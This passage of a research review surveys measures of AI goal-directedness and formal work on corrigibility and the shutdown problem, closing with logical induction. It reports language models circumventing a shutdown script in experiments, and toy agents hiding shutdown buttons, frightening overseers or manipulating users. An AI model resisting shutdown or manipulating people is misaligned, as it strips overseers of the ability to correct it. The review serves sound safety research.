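Here π is the system's actual policy and *U* is the utility function we suspect it of pursuing. Each *D* is a decision, Pa_D is the information available when the system makes it, and |dom(*D*)| is the number of possible actions. The policies π′ belong to imaginary agents that pursue *U* with different degrees of success. Each is a "maximum entropy" policy, meaning it is as random as its level of success allows, so that we assume nothing about the agent beyond its goal and how well it achieves it.

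Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or right, there is no ice, and it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. To find its score:

1. Guess at a goal, such as a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. Construct the imaginary agents. In this case, each goes towards the cheese with some fixed probability.
3. Find the one that best predicts the mouse. This is the one that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, and the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's choices is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.
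4. Subtract the result for random guessing, which is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The score is 0.19.

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

The mouse in the last row always avoids the cheese, which makes it as predictable as the mouse that always gets it. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. MEG is invariant under scaling and translation, two conditions that MacDermott had set for a measure of optimisation a year earlier, but the last row shows that it violates strict monotonicity. MEG is also zero for any goal the system can't affect.

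MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on simulated agents crossing a small grid beside a cliff, with a wind that sometimes blew them off course. The score fell towards zero as the agents acted more randomly. It also fell when the target area was larger, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of trying. But the score stayed high for larger targets when an algorithm searched for the most predictive goal. The agents were heading for the nearest part of the target, so "reach these few squares" predicted their movements better than the goal the experimenters had set.

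MEG and the definition of an agent in *Discovering Agents* can give different results for the same system. A working thermostat scores highly on MEG because the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees predicts everything it does, but on its own it does not meet the *Discovering Agents* definition. A mouse that reliably changes its preferred side when the cheese moves, but goes to that side only 60 per cent of the time, meets the definition but scores just 0.02 on MEG.

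The score also depends heavily on the choice of goals. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation, like the robot that only twitches, gets the maximum score if the goal can be to perform exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think we would learn little from measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. If the experimenter leaves out the real goal, the score may be far too low. Even two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a single different first step takes them into different parts of the world, so a MEG score is an unreliable guide to what a system will do in new settings.

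*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises MEG on conceptual and technical grounds and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. *The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that a measure like MEG makes the observer's interpretation explicit, because it always names the goals under consideration. This reply works if we want to know which of two systems pursues a given goal more consistently, but not if we have no idea what a system is pursuing.

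### Whether language models try their hardest

A beginner at chess may want to win as much as a grandmaster does, but would get a lower MEG score for that goal. Tom Everitt, who helped to develop both measures above, has since tried to separate effort from ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal:

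$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual performance} - \text{random performance}}{\text{performance at full capability} - \text{random performance}}$$

For example, suppose a model has five blocks between 5 and 10 cm high and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. Choosing blocks at random gives an average height of 15 cm. If the model could average 17 cm by using all its ability but averages 16 cm, it scores 0.5. A weaker model that uses all its ability to average 16 cm scores 1.

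The experimenters estimated full capability by testing each part of a task separately. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement had a typical error of 10 per cent. They first asked the model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its error. They then simulated 10,000 towers built by an agent that made errors of that size and always chose the two blocks it estimated to be tallest.

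In other tasks, models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, either on paper or by moving them one at a time. When a model had to move the blocks, a fifth of its actions went wrong at random, and a fifth of the replies it received included an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks.

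Most of the models didn't make full use of their abilities. They all took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. GPT-4o could build a specified arrangement almost perfectly, but did no better than the other models when it also had to choose the arrangement, so it got a lower score.

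The measure put the models in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Everitt and colleagues found a similar order in how persistently models rebuilt a tower that kept falling down, except for the Gemini models, and in how many measurements they took of a single block, except for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

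All of these tests used blocks, so they provide little evidence about other settings. Everitt and colleagues would like to see hundreds of tasks across dozens of domains. The tests also measured only the goal in the prompt. Developers may train a model to keep its answers short or finish quickly, and it could be pursuing those goals very consistently when it takes one measurement and moves on.

### Whether models' preferences fit a utility function

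To look for goals that nobody put in the prompt, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. These ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property, and the model could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question in both orders and then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. They allowed for inconsistency by giving each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

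$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, the model should choose the better outcome 84 per cent of the time.

The fit was better for larger models. A model that answered at random would have circular preferences, like the ticket program's, in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models had them in fewer than 1 per cent. Their utilities for gambles were also close to the average utility of the possible results. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models chose the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models in a meaningful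 sense.

A lack of cycles is weak evidence for this, because a program that always chose the alphabetically first outcome would have no cycles either. The results about gambles are stronger evidence. But nearly all the evidence is models' stated preferences, and even the answer to the museum question is only a statement. Averaging over both orders would also make a model that always answered "A" look perfectly indifferent, even though it hadn't compared the outcomes.

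A model's stated preferences can conflict with one another. Mazeika and colleagues fitted curves to GPT-4o's answers and calculated from them that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They add that the model may deny this preference when asked directly. Neither result shows how the model would allocate medicine.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that they could predict the fitted utilities from a model's internal activity, more accurately in larger models. This suggests that the models represent something like a ranking of outcomes. But information in a network doesn't have to guide what the network does, as the theorems about world models also showed. Larger models had more similar utilities, and the researchers suspect this is because the models learn from much of the same text. A model could learn from that text how people usually rank outcomes and repeat the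 ranking when asked, without pursuing the outcomes it ranks highly. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) accepts the stronger reading and uses the same method to study models' educational values. It would be safer to check first whether the utilities predict what models do when they have tools and a task.

### Whether failures look like the pursuit of a goal

A system pursuing the wrong goal should fail in a consistent way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, ran models on the same task at least 30 times and divided their errors into two parts. Bias is the error that remains when you average over all the runs, and variance is how much the runs differ from one another. The study calls variance's share of the total "error-incoherence":

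$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

One of their tasks was repairing software, with automatic tests to check the result. For a single test, the calculation works out like this:

| Runs that pass the test | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

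The nearly perfect model gets the highest score for incoherence, because its few failures are exceptions to what it usually does.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software repair and questions about AI safety. In every case, error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or less coherent on the hardest ones. The trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

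Hägele and colleagues also trained networks to imitate, step by step, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, they improved faster at identifying the lowest point than at moving steadily toward it. The researchers expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that this technical meaning of "incoherence" is uninteresting and that the Anthropic paper switches between it and the ordinary meaning. The table supports this objection, since few people would call a worker incoherent for getting something right nine times out of ten. RobertM also argues that the experiments couldn't justify conclusions about future alignment, whatever their results.

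A model can fail much less often while a larger share of its remaining failures are inconsistent, as happens between the second and third rows of the table. This answers a commenter under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, who asked how anyone could think agents were becoming less coherent when the whole industry wants models to stay coherent for longer on the tasks set by METR, an evaluation organisation.

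*Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that Hägele and colleagues' experiments don't determine their conclusion. Their main comparison sorts questions by how long models reason about them, which they acknowledge also sorts the questions by difficulty. They therefore compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, and found that the longer attempts were more incoherent but about equally accurate. This is better evidence, though a model may also reason for longer *because* an attempt has started badly. According to *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, a single score hides at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

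Hägele and colleagues point out the most serious limitation themselves. Their tasks mostly had clear right answers, and they don't think the models' training objectives were meaningfully wrong. They worry that if developers trained a capable system on the wrong objective, bias would come to dominate, because the other errors would shrink as the system improved. So we can learn something from the study about how models fail at tasks they were trained to do properly, but much less about systems that have learned the wrong goal.

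### Newer models, and goals the experimenter didn't choose

The models in these studies are now well behind the best ones, and the work on later models is more scattered. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) had models play the board game Risk under time pressure and analysed 946 of their plans. Gemini mentioned the final objective in 58.5 per cent of its plans, compared with 3.1 per cent for Claude and 0.4 per cent for GPT-5.1. The average gain was 5.2 territories on turns with such plans and 4.1 on other turns. But Gemini mentioned the objective more often when it already held more territory, so the plans may not have caused the gains. A model can also pursue the objective without mentioning it in every plan.

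*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes another approach, a test by Chiappetta and Mahari of whether a system keeps its goal when instructions are ambiguous or someone tries to redirect it. At the lowest level, a system only reacts. At the next, it can state its goal but is easily diverted from it. This test is closer to what Flint meant by optimisation, and it would help distinguish a system that pursues a goal from one that merely mentions it.

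Even so, the result would depend on which goal the experimenter had in mind. Suppose a model always measures each block once and builds whatever tower looks best. Everitt and colleagues would find it only weakly goal-directed. Hägele and colleagues would probably find its errors incoherent, since each tower would depend on chance variation in the measurements. But if the experimenter supplied the goal "finish in as few steps as possible", MEG would give the same model a high score.

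Looking inside the model might show which description is right. MacDermott and colleagues hope to apply MEG to goals defined over a network's internal states. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of behaviour with evidence about what a model represents. It warns that good behaviour will become a weaker sign of good goals as models get more capable, because behaving well may also help a system achieve other goals. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* objects that this approach also leaves it unclear where a goal begins and ends. To find a goal in a network, researchers still need some idea of what counts as one.

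## Corrigibility, a safety property still without an agreed definition

If a powerful system reliably let people correct it, its developers could recover from giving it the wrong goal even if they couldn't find that goal in the network. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes such a system informally. The system tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports the fault. It stays correctable as it changes itself or builds other systems.

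Soares and colleagues rejected two obvious ways to make an agent corrigible. The first is to penalise deception, but an agent that still wants to protect its goals would look for ways to mislead people that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. The second is to make the agent unsure of its goals. An agent told to maximise people's internal satisfaction might then study whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

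### The shutdown problem

To make the question precise, they studied an agent with a shutdown button. The agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. Its utility function should meet five desiderata:

- The agent has reason to shut down if someone presses the button.
- It has no reason to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
- It has no reason to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
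- It builds successors and helpers only if they obey shutdown commands too.
- Otherwise, it maximises its normal utility function, which may contain mistakes.

The simplest design uses the normal utility function if nobody presses the button and a shutdown utility function if somebody does. Suppose a construction robot gets 10 units of utility for a day's building and 2 for shutting down on request, and there is a 50 per cent chance of a request. If it leaves the button alone, its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. If hiding the button reduces the utility from building by 1 but cuts the chance of a request to 10 per cent, the expected utility of hiding it is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3, so the robot hides it.

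Giving the robot more utility for shutting down creates the opposite problem, an incentive to get the button pressed. If shutdown is worth 20, carrying on as normal has an expected value of 15. Frightening the programmers so that they press the button 90 per cent of the time, again with a loss of 1 if they don't press it, has an expected value of 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9.

### Utility indifference

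Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors, had proposed adding a correction *f* to the shutdown utility so that the agent expects the same total either way:

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S + f(a) & \text{if somebody does} \end{cases}$$

$$f(a) = E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed};\, a] - E[U_S \mid \text{pressed};\, a]$$

Here *U*_N is the normal utility, *U*_S is the shutdown utility and *a* is the agent's first action. If the robot carries on, the correction is 10 − 2 = 8, so it gets 10 whether or not anyone presses the button. It would get only 9 either way if it hid the button, so it carries on. It also shuts down on request, because by then the correction is fixed and can't affect which final action is best.

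Suppose the robot adds a crane to the site, and could build 0.1 units more by not connecting it to the shutdown button. An unconnected crane would keep swinging after a shutdown, which scores −1,000 under the shutdown utility. But the correction would then grow to 10.1 + 1,000 = 1,010.1, so the robot would expect 10.1 whether or not the button is pressed. It expects only 10 if it connects the crane, so it leaves the crane unconnected. Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, the agent won't accept any cost, however small, to keep itself or its creations open to shutdown, because the correction makes up for all the harm that would follow.

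The design also rewards a kind of wishful thinking. In another example, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so its expected utility from watching the toss is 5. Suppose it can build an arm that presses the shutdown button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10, and the correction gives the agent the same amount if the arm presses the button. The agent therefore builds the arm, which breaks the rule against causing its own shutdown.

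Small changes to the correction also matter. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a cruder version, which rewards the agent with whatever it would expect once it had reached the state where the button is. Such an agent may still have reason to avoid reaching that state.

Causal indifference, a later design that Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, repairs the failures with the crane and the coin. The agent imagines that an outside force sets the button, so that nothing it does can affect whether somebody presses the button. It then adds its normal utility with the button forced off to its shutdown utility with the button forced on.

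| Action | Simple combination | Utility indifference | Causal indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on, with the crane connected | 6 | 10 | 12 |
| Hide the button | 8.3 | 9 | 11 |
| Leave the crane unconnected | −495 | 10.1 | −989.9 |

The highest score in each column is for a different action, and only causal indifference leads the robot to carry on and connect the crane. Causal indifference also removes the reason to build the arm, since forcing the button off doesn't change how the coin lands. But an agent that ignores its influence on the button has no reason to keep people informed. If the robot noticed a crack in the foundations, it wouldn't give up any building time to tell the programmers, even if knowing about the crack would make them press the button.

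### Defining control by what happens to the human

That failure suggests that a definition has to include the person at the button. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, use the example of a chat bot trained to keep people talking. It might talk a user out of leaving, or open a new window after the user closes the old one. They define a property called shutdown instructability, which has three parts:

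- Obedience: the agent, with any helpers it has created, is certain to shut down if the human asks.
- Vigilance: the human asks for shutdown whenever they would expect continuing to be worse than stopping, given what they know.
- Caution: shutting the agent down would leave the human no worse off, on average, than a neutral level that we can call zero.

Without the requirement of caution, an agent could meet the definition even if it took control of a hospital's power supply, so that stopping it would be even worse than letting it misbehave. A vigilant person would then have no reason to ask for shutdown.

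An agent with all three properties has an expected value of at least zero to the human. A vigilant human asks for shutdown whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, and the agent obeys. The human therefore does at least as well as if the agent always shut down, and caution guarantees that always shutting down is worth at least zero.

Carey and Everitt also connect their definition with Alex Turner's idea of non-obstruction. Roughly, an agent is non-obstructive if keeping it running would be at least as good as shutting it down, even if people came to want something else. They prove that for changes of mind that don't make people less vigilant, an agent is non-obstructive exactly when it is obedient and ensures vigilance. An agent that merely guesses correctly when to shut down may fail this test. In their example, a chatbot manipulates a user, works out what the user really wants,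 and does the opposite of what the user says. This could serve the user well for a while, but if the user came to care only about being obeyed, the chatbot would be worth −1, compared with 0 for shutdown.

Carey and Everitt's definition covers obedience, working safety measures and obedient successors, but manipulation only in part. They concede that an agent could cure cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power. A vigilant person would let it continue, because the total effect is still good. The 2015 description of corrigibility forbids *attempts* to manipulate, which makes it partly about intentions. Carey and Everitt prefer a definition based on behaviour, which can be tested without access to the agent's internals.

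Their framework also shows what earlier designs assume. Both kinds of indifference lead to instructable agents only if an agent that doesn't care about the button also happens to leave people vigilant. In another design, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the agent pursues the human's utility while learning it from the human's actions. This design meets all the 2015 criteria in some toy problems, but the agent may ignore a person who acts irrationally, or any person if its initial beliefs about human values are wrong.

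Carey and Everitt propose a simple alternative in which the agent maximises any objective subject to obedience, vigilance and caution. But vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility function. If programmers could write that function down, they could tell the agent to maximise it and would have much less need for a shutdown button.

### Thornley's theorem and the way around it

Elliott Thornley's approach doesn't require anyone to know the human's utility function. He asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to cause or prevent this, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, restates his first theorem, which makes six assumptions about the agent:

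- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- It prefers a higher chance of a better result.
- It doesn't mind moving probability between results it finds equally good.
- It plans by predicting what it will choose later.
- It doesn't care in itself whether it has interfered with the button.

The theorem shows that if such an agent prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses the button, it will reliably try to prevent a press. If it prefers what it expects to happen when somebody does press it, it will try to cause a press.

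An agent could avoid the problem by having no preference between the options. Utility indifference does this by making their values exactly equal, but a slight improvement to either option then creates a preference, so the correction has to change with every action. Incomplete preferences are more stable because the agent can still lack a preference after one option improves, just as someone with no preference between a violin and a canoe may still have none when offered a slightly better violin.

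Thornley therefore proposes agents that have preferences only between histories of the same length, where length is how long the agent runs before shutdown. Such an agent prefers a good hour's work to a bad one, but has no preference between an hour's work and a day's. According to *Towards shutdownable agents*, a 2026 post about training such agents, he proves that under some further conditions the agent will be neutral, meaning that it never accepts worse results at each length just to change the chances of the different lengths.

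The post gives the example of an agent writing a legal brief:

| | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Score if late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave shutdown alone | 65% | 3 | 9 | 5.1 |
| Pay to delay it | 25% | 1 | 7 | 5.5 |

An ordinary maximiser pays for the delay. A neutral agent doesn't, because its brief would be worse whenever shutdown came.

The original 2015 list of corrigibility requirements includes repairing a broken shutdown button, though Thornley's three conditions do not. A neutral agent wouldn't give anything up to make that repair, because repairing the button also changes how likely the agent is to be shut down at different times.

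Thorstad objects to both the theorem and the remedy. When he tells his dog to drop something disgusting, the dog drops it, though it would have preferred to eat it if he had said nothing. Similarly, an agent might generally want to keep running but want to stop once someone asks. The request is evidence that continuing could be dangerous, and an agent that cares about human preferences would also mind ignoring it. In that case, Thornley's assumption about interfering with the button fails.

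This is a good reply for agents that already care about what people want. But an agent that drugs people to satisfy them would learn from a request to stop only that somebody is about to interfere. Thorstad accepts that agents could be this indifferent to human preferences, but he wants an argument that they would be. Thornley does argue that it would be difficult to make agents that always do what we want. Thorstad replies that his dog doesn't always obey him but won't eat him, and he thinks Thornley's point falls far short of showing that an agent would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

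He objects that the remedy makes agents less useful. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin if it stops on time and 100 if it presses a button to keep running. A perfectly neutral agent presses the button half the time and collects 50.5 coins on average, when it could have had 100. *Towards shutdownable agents* replies that collecting as many coins as possible would require a preference for running longer, which makes agents liable to resist shutdown. The loss in the legal brief example is smaller, at 0.4 points out of 5.5. How much performance to give up depends on priorities and on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without this training.

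### Tests on trained models

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to train agents to be neutral about how long they run before shutdown. An agent does the same task many times, and its reward for choosing a given length falls as it repeats that choice. It gets the most reward by varying the length while doing as well as it can at each one.

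Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended this to larger networks and language models. Some of their results for language models turned out to depend partly on the order of the options, so they repeated the experiments and reported the new results in an update on 7 October 2026. They measured neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choice of length. With two lengths, an even split scores 1, a three-to-one split scores 0.81, and always choosing the same length scores 0.

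On new coin-collecting tasks, agents trained this way scored about 0.75, compared with 0 for agents trained normally. They were also 11 to 17 per cent better at collecting the coins available in whichever length they chose. Four language models, including Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b, scored between 0.65 and 0.88 after this training, compared with less than 0.06 after ordinary training. These models almost always chose the better piece of work for a given length.

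In the more important test, the language models answered questions they hadn't seen in training, like the one about the legal brief. They accepted a loss to influence shutdown 5 to 20 percentage points less often than after ordinary training, and 17 to 27 points less often when there was little to gain. This is the best evidence so far that a proposal from this literature can change how trained models choose. But the models were answering written questions about imaginary shutdowns, so the results have the same weakness as the stated preferences in *Utility Engineering*.

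Thorstad reviews an experiment that tested what models do when a shutdown interrupts their work. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all from 2025, got around the script and continued between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. Telling the models to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 2 per cent of the time when told that this instruction took priority over all others.

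Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda then found that resistance disappeared in three leading models when the instructions also explained how to comply. Thorstad adds that the experiment involved one task and no serious harm. *ShutdownMod* (2026) is a method for turning any record of an agent's steps into a shutdown test, so it could reduce the reliance on a single task.

Even perfect behaviour in tests wouldn't show what a model would do in a very different situation. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar prove that under certain conditions a trained agent would probably avoid shutdown in such a situation. They assume that training fixes an agent's rewards only in situations it has seen, and that all reward functions that fit the training are equally likely. In a new situation, a patient agent can either shut down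 or move to states that it can revisit. Shutting down is best only if it has a higher reward than each of those states, because the agent can collect their rewards repeatedly. With nine such states, shutting down is best under at most one in ten of the possible reward functions.

Thorstad answers that real models generalise, so a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one. He is surely right that the possibilities aren't equally likely, but this doesn't tell us which ones training favours. Paul Christiano has argued that rewarding deference in training could make corrigibility stable, so that a roughly corrigible system would correct its own remaining errors. Others worry that a system would learn to protect its goals instead. *The Veto Variable* concludes that no result has yet settled the question.

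### Nayebi's ranked values

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi's paper for a January 2026 workshop, makes the most ambitious claim, that it offers "the first complete formal solution to corrigibility" in a version of the shutdown problem. In each round the agent can act, shut down, or propose an action and wait for approval. Its five utilities reward waiting for approval, keeping the off switch available, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The agent adds them together, weighted so that the task can never outweigh safety.

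For example, let the weights be 100, 80, 60, 50 and 1, and let the task be worth between −10 and 10. Waiting scores +1 for deference and acting without approval scores −1, so failing to wait loses the agent 200 points. The agent could gain at most 120 + 50 + 20 = 190 points from truthfulness, low impact and the task together, so it waits.

Nayebi claims that the design meets all five desiderata. The arithmetic for a single round is convincing, but largely because the most heavily weighted utility directly rewards the behaviour that the theorem derives. The desideratum about successors gets even less support, because the theorem assumes that everything the agent creates inherits its values. In the crane example, however, the robot could choose whether to connect the crane, and the difficulty was giving it an incentive to do so.

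The theorem for many rounds allows for mistakes in learning and planning, but its conditions are very restrictive. A safety margin, which is no larger than the fourth weight, must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times a total that includes the four largest weights, where γ is how much the agent values the next round relative to the present one. That total is more than four times the fourth weight, so the conditions can hold only if γ is less than 1/9. An agent that cares so little about the future would have little reason to resist shutdown anyway, and the theorem does not cover the hard cases, which involve agents that plan far ahead.

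Nayebi acknowledges other limits. The design isn't ready to use in language models, because developers would first have to find ways to learn the five utilities. The result that the agent benefits people relies on Carey and Everitt's theorem, which assumes vigilance and caution. And if an attacker can rewrite the agent, no program can determine in every case whether the modified agent will ever misbehave, for the same reason that no program can determine in every case whether another program will stop. Checking for misbehavior within a limited number of steps is feasible.

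### What mathematics can settle

Researchers have built on one another's work on corrigibility more than in most of the field. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) and Nayebi both start by restating the 2015 desiderata. Taylor's design corrected specific failures of Armstrong's, and Carey and Everitt worked out what both designs assume. In Lakatos's terms, this is encouraging, because researchers can say exactly which problem each change solved.

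But researchers have also changed the requirements. Thornley's three conditions do not cover successor systems. Thorstad drops the rule against causing shutdown and considers only situations in which continuing would lead to an existential catastrophe. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson go further in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) and propose building systems whose goal is to shut down. If such a system escaped human control, it would switch itself off. Soares and colleagues had warned that an agent like this might cause harm to make people press the shutdown button. Goldstein and Robinson reply that this problem is less serious than it seems, partly because a system with access to its own off switch would use it.

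The dispute is about whether causing one's own shutdown is a fault, as in the 2015 list, or a useful safeguard, and it can arise without anyone making a mathematical mistake. A similar choice is how much effort an agent should put into staying correctable. An agent that makes no effort leaves the crane unconnected. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent that makes as much effort as possible might waste enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

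Even "shut down" needs a definition. A robot operating a crane may drop its load if it stops at once, but it may need to keep running for days if it makes the site safe first. Carey and Everitt also consider a system that runs an electricity network and one that has delegated its work to other agents.

A definition would be more likely to be widely accepted if people first agreed on verdicts in cases like these, as mathematicians already agreed about long division. They could then check whether definitions that start from different ideas pick out the same agents. The theorem linking obedience and vigilance to non-obstruction is a small result of this kind, but it holds only for people who remain vigilant. Engineers want corrigible systems because they expect to get some of people's values wrong, so they would also need to be able to apply the definition without knowing everything people value.

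## What the programme has produced and how it has been judged

Researchers have made more progress on belief than on corrigibility. Their two most developed theories are logical induction, which is about what to believe when there is too little time to think, and infra-Bayesianism, which is about what to believe when every available description of the world is wrong.

### Logical induction

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published *Logical Induction* in 2016. It addresses uncertainty about things that follow from what someone already knows but that they haven't had time to work out. For example, someone might have the full blueprint of a box with a chute but no time to work out where a ball will come out. The method treats beliefs about mathematics as prices in a market.

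A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents represents a belief that the statement is 30 per cent likely. Each day a slow but reliable theorem prover adds to the list of proved statements, and the market sets new prices. A trader is any reasonably fast program that decides what to buy and sell based on the prices.

Suppose a statement and its negation both cost 60 cents. A trader can sell one share of each for $1.20, and will have to pay out exactly $1, because exactly one of them is true. If the market made this mistake every day, the trader could make 20 cents a day forever at no risk. More formally, let *T*ᵢ be the trader's deals on day *i*, and let *D*ₙ be everything proved by day *n*. The trader exploits the market if the set

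$$\{\, W(T_1 + \dots + T_n) \;:\; n \ge 1,\; W \text{ consistent with } D_n \,\}$$

has a lower limit but no upper limit. Each *W* is a way of labelling statements true or false that fits the proofs so far, and *W*(…) is the trader's balance if those labels are right. So the trader never risks more than a fixed sum, but its possible winnings grow without limit. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader can exploit.

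Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such a market exists by showing how to compute its prices:

1. On day *n*, take the first *n* programs from a list that includes every efficient trader.
2. Cap each program's losses, and scale down the later ones so that the total possible loss stays finite.
3. Add all their deals together, as if one large firm were making them.
4. Find prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing, whichever statements turn out to be true.

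If some trader on the list could exploit these prices, the firm's gains would also be unlimited, because it includes a share of that trader's deals and the other traders' losses are capped. But step 4 keeps the firm's total gain finite, so no trader on the list can exploit the prices.

Step 4 works only if deals change gradually with prices. If a trader bought a share whenever the price was below 50 cents and sold one otherwise, it would trade at every price. The definition therefore requires the trader to buy less and less as the price approaches 50 cents, and to do nothing at 50 cents. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that suitable prices exist for all the statements at once.

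### What follows from the definition, and what doesn't

This condition implies that the price of each statement settles down over time and that the final prices obey the laws of probability. If a fast program prints an endless list of provable statements, the market will eventually price each new one close to $1 on the day it appears, even if its proof would take vastly longer to find. Prices also come to reflect sensible odds for statements that the market can't work out in time. For example, the price of "this very distant digit of pi is a 7" will be about 10 cents, unless there is a fast way to predict such digits.

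The market also develops self-trust, which matters for the problem of successors. Its price for a statement is close to its current estimate of what that price will be on a chosen later day. It also comes to assign a high probability to its axioms not leading to a contradiction within any computable number of steps, however large. Gödel's and Löb's theorems prevent a formal system from proving its own reliability in general, but a reasoner can still assign its own reliability a high probability.

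The definition of a logical inductor meets Altair's standard for a good definition, because Garrabrant and colleagues derived many properties from it that they hadn't written into it. No one could use their algorithm in practice, because it simulates a growing number of traders and searches for prices by brute force. The guarantees also apply only in the long run. A trader that wins a billion dollars and then stops winning hasn't exploited the market, so a logical inductor can be badly wrong for a very long time.

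Logical induction is also not a theory of choice. *November 2019 Research Thoughts* (Demski, 2019) describes Demski's long attempt to combine it with updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before seeing any evidence. Around December 2018 he turned against treating learning and decision-making as separate problems and began to favour learning theory, in which researchers prove limits on how much worse a learner does than the best available strategy.

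Abram Demski still uses logical induction, but for a different purpose. According to his MATS page for applicants, he has set aside perfecting decision theory to study something slightly closer to what happens at AI companies. He models human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and AI progress as another, and asks when the first should trust the second.

### Infra-Bayesianism

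Kosoy's programme began with learning theory. In a series of posts from 2020, she and Alexander Appel set out infra-Bayesianism to deal with agents too small to hold a complete description of their world.

In ordinary Bayesian reasoning each hypothesis gives a probability for everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a *set* of probability distributions, which lets it describe part of the world and leave the rest open. The agent chooses the action with the best worst case:

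$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \min_{\mu \in K} \; E_\mu[u \mid a]$$

Here *K* is the set of distributions, μ is one of them, and *u* is the agent's utility.

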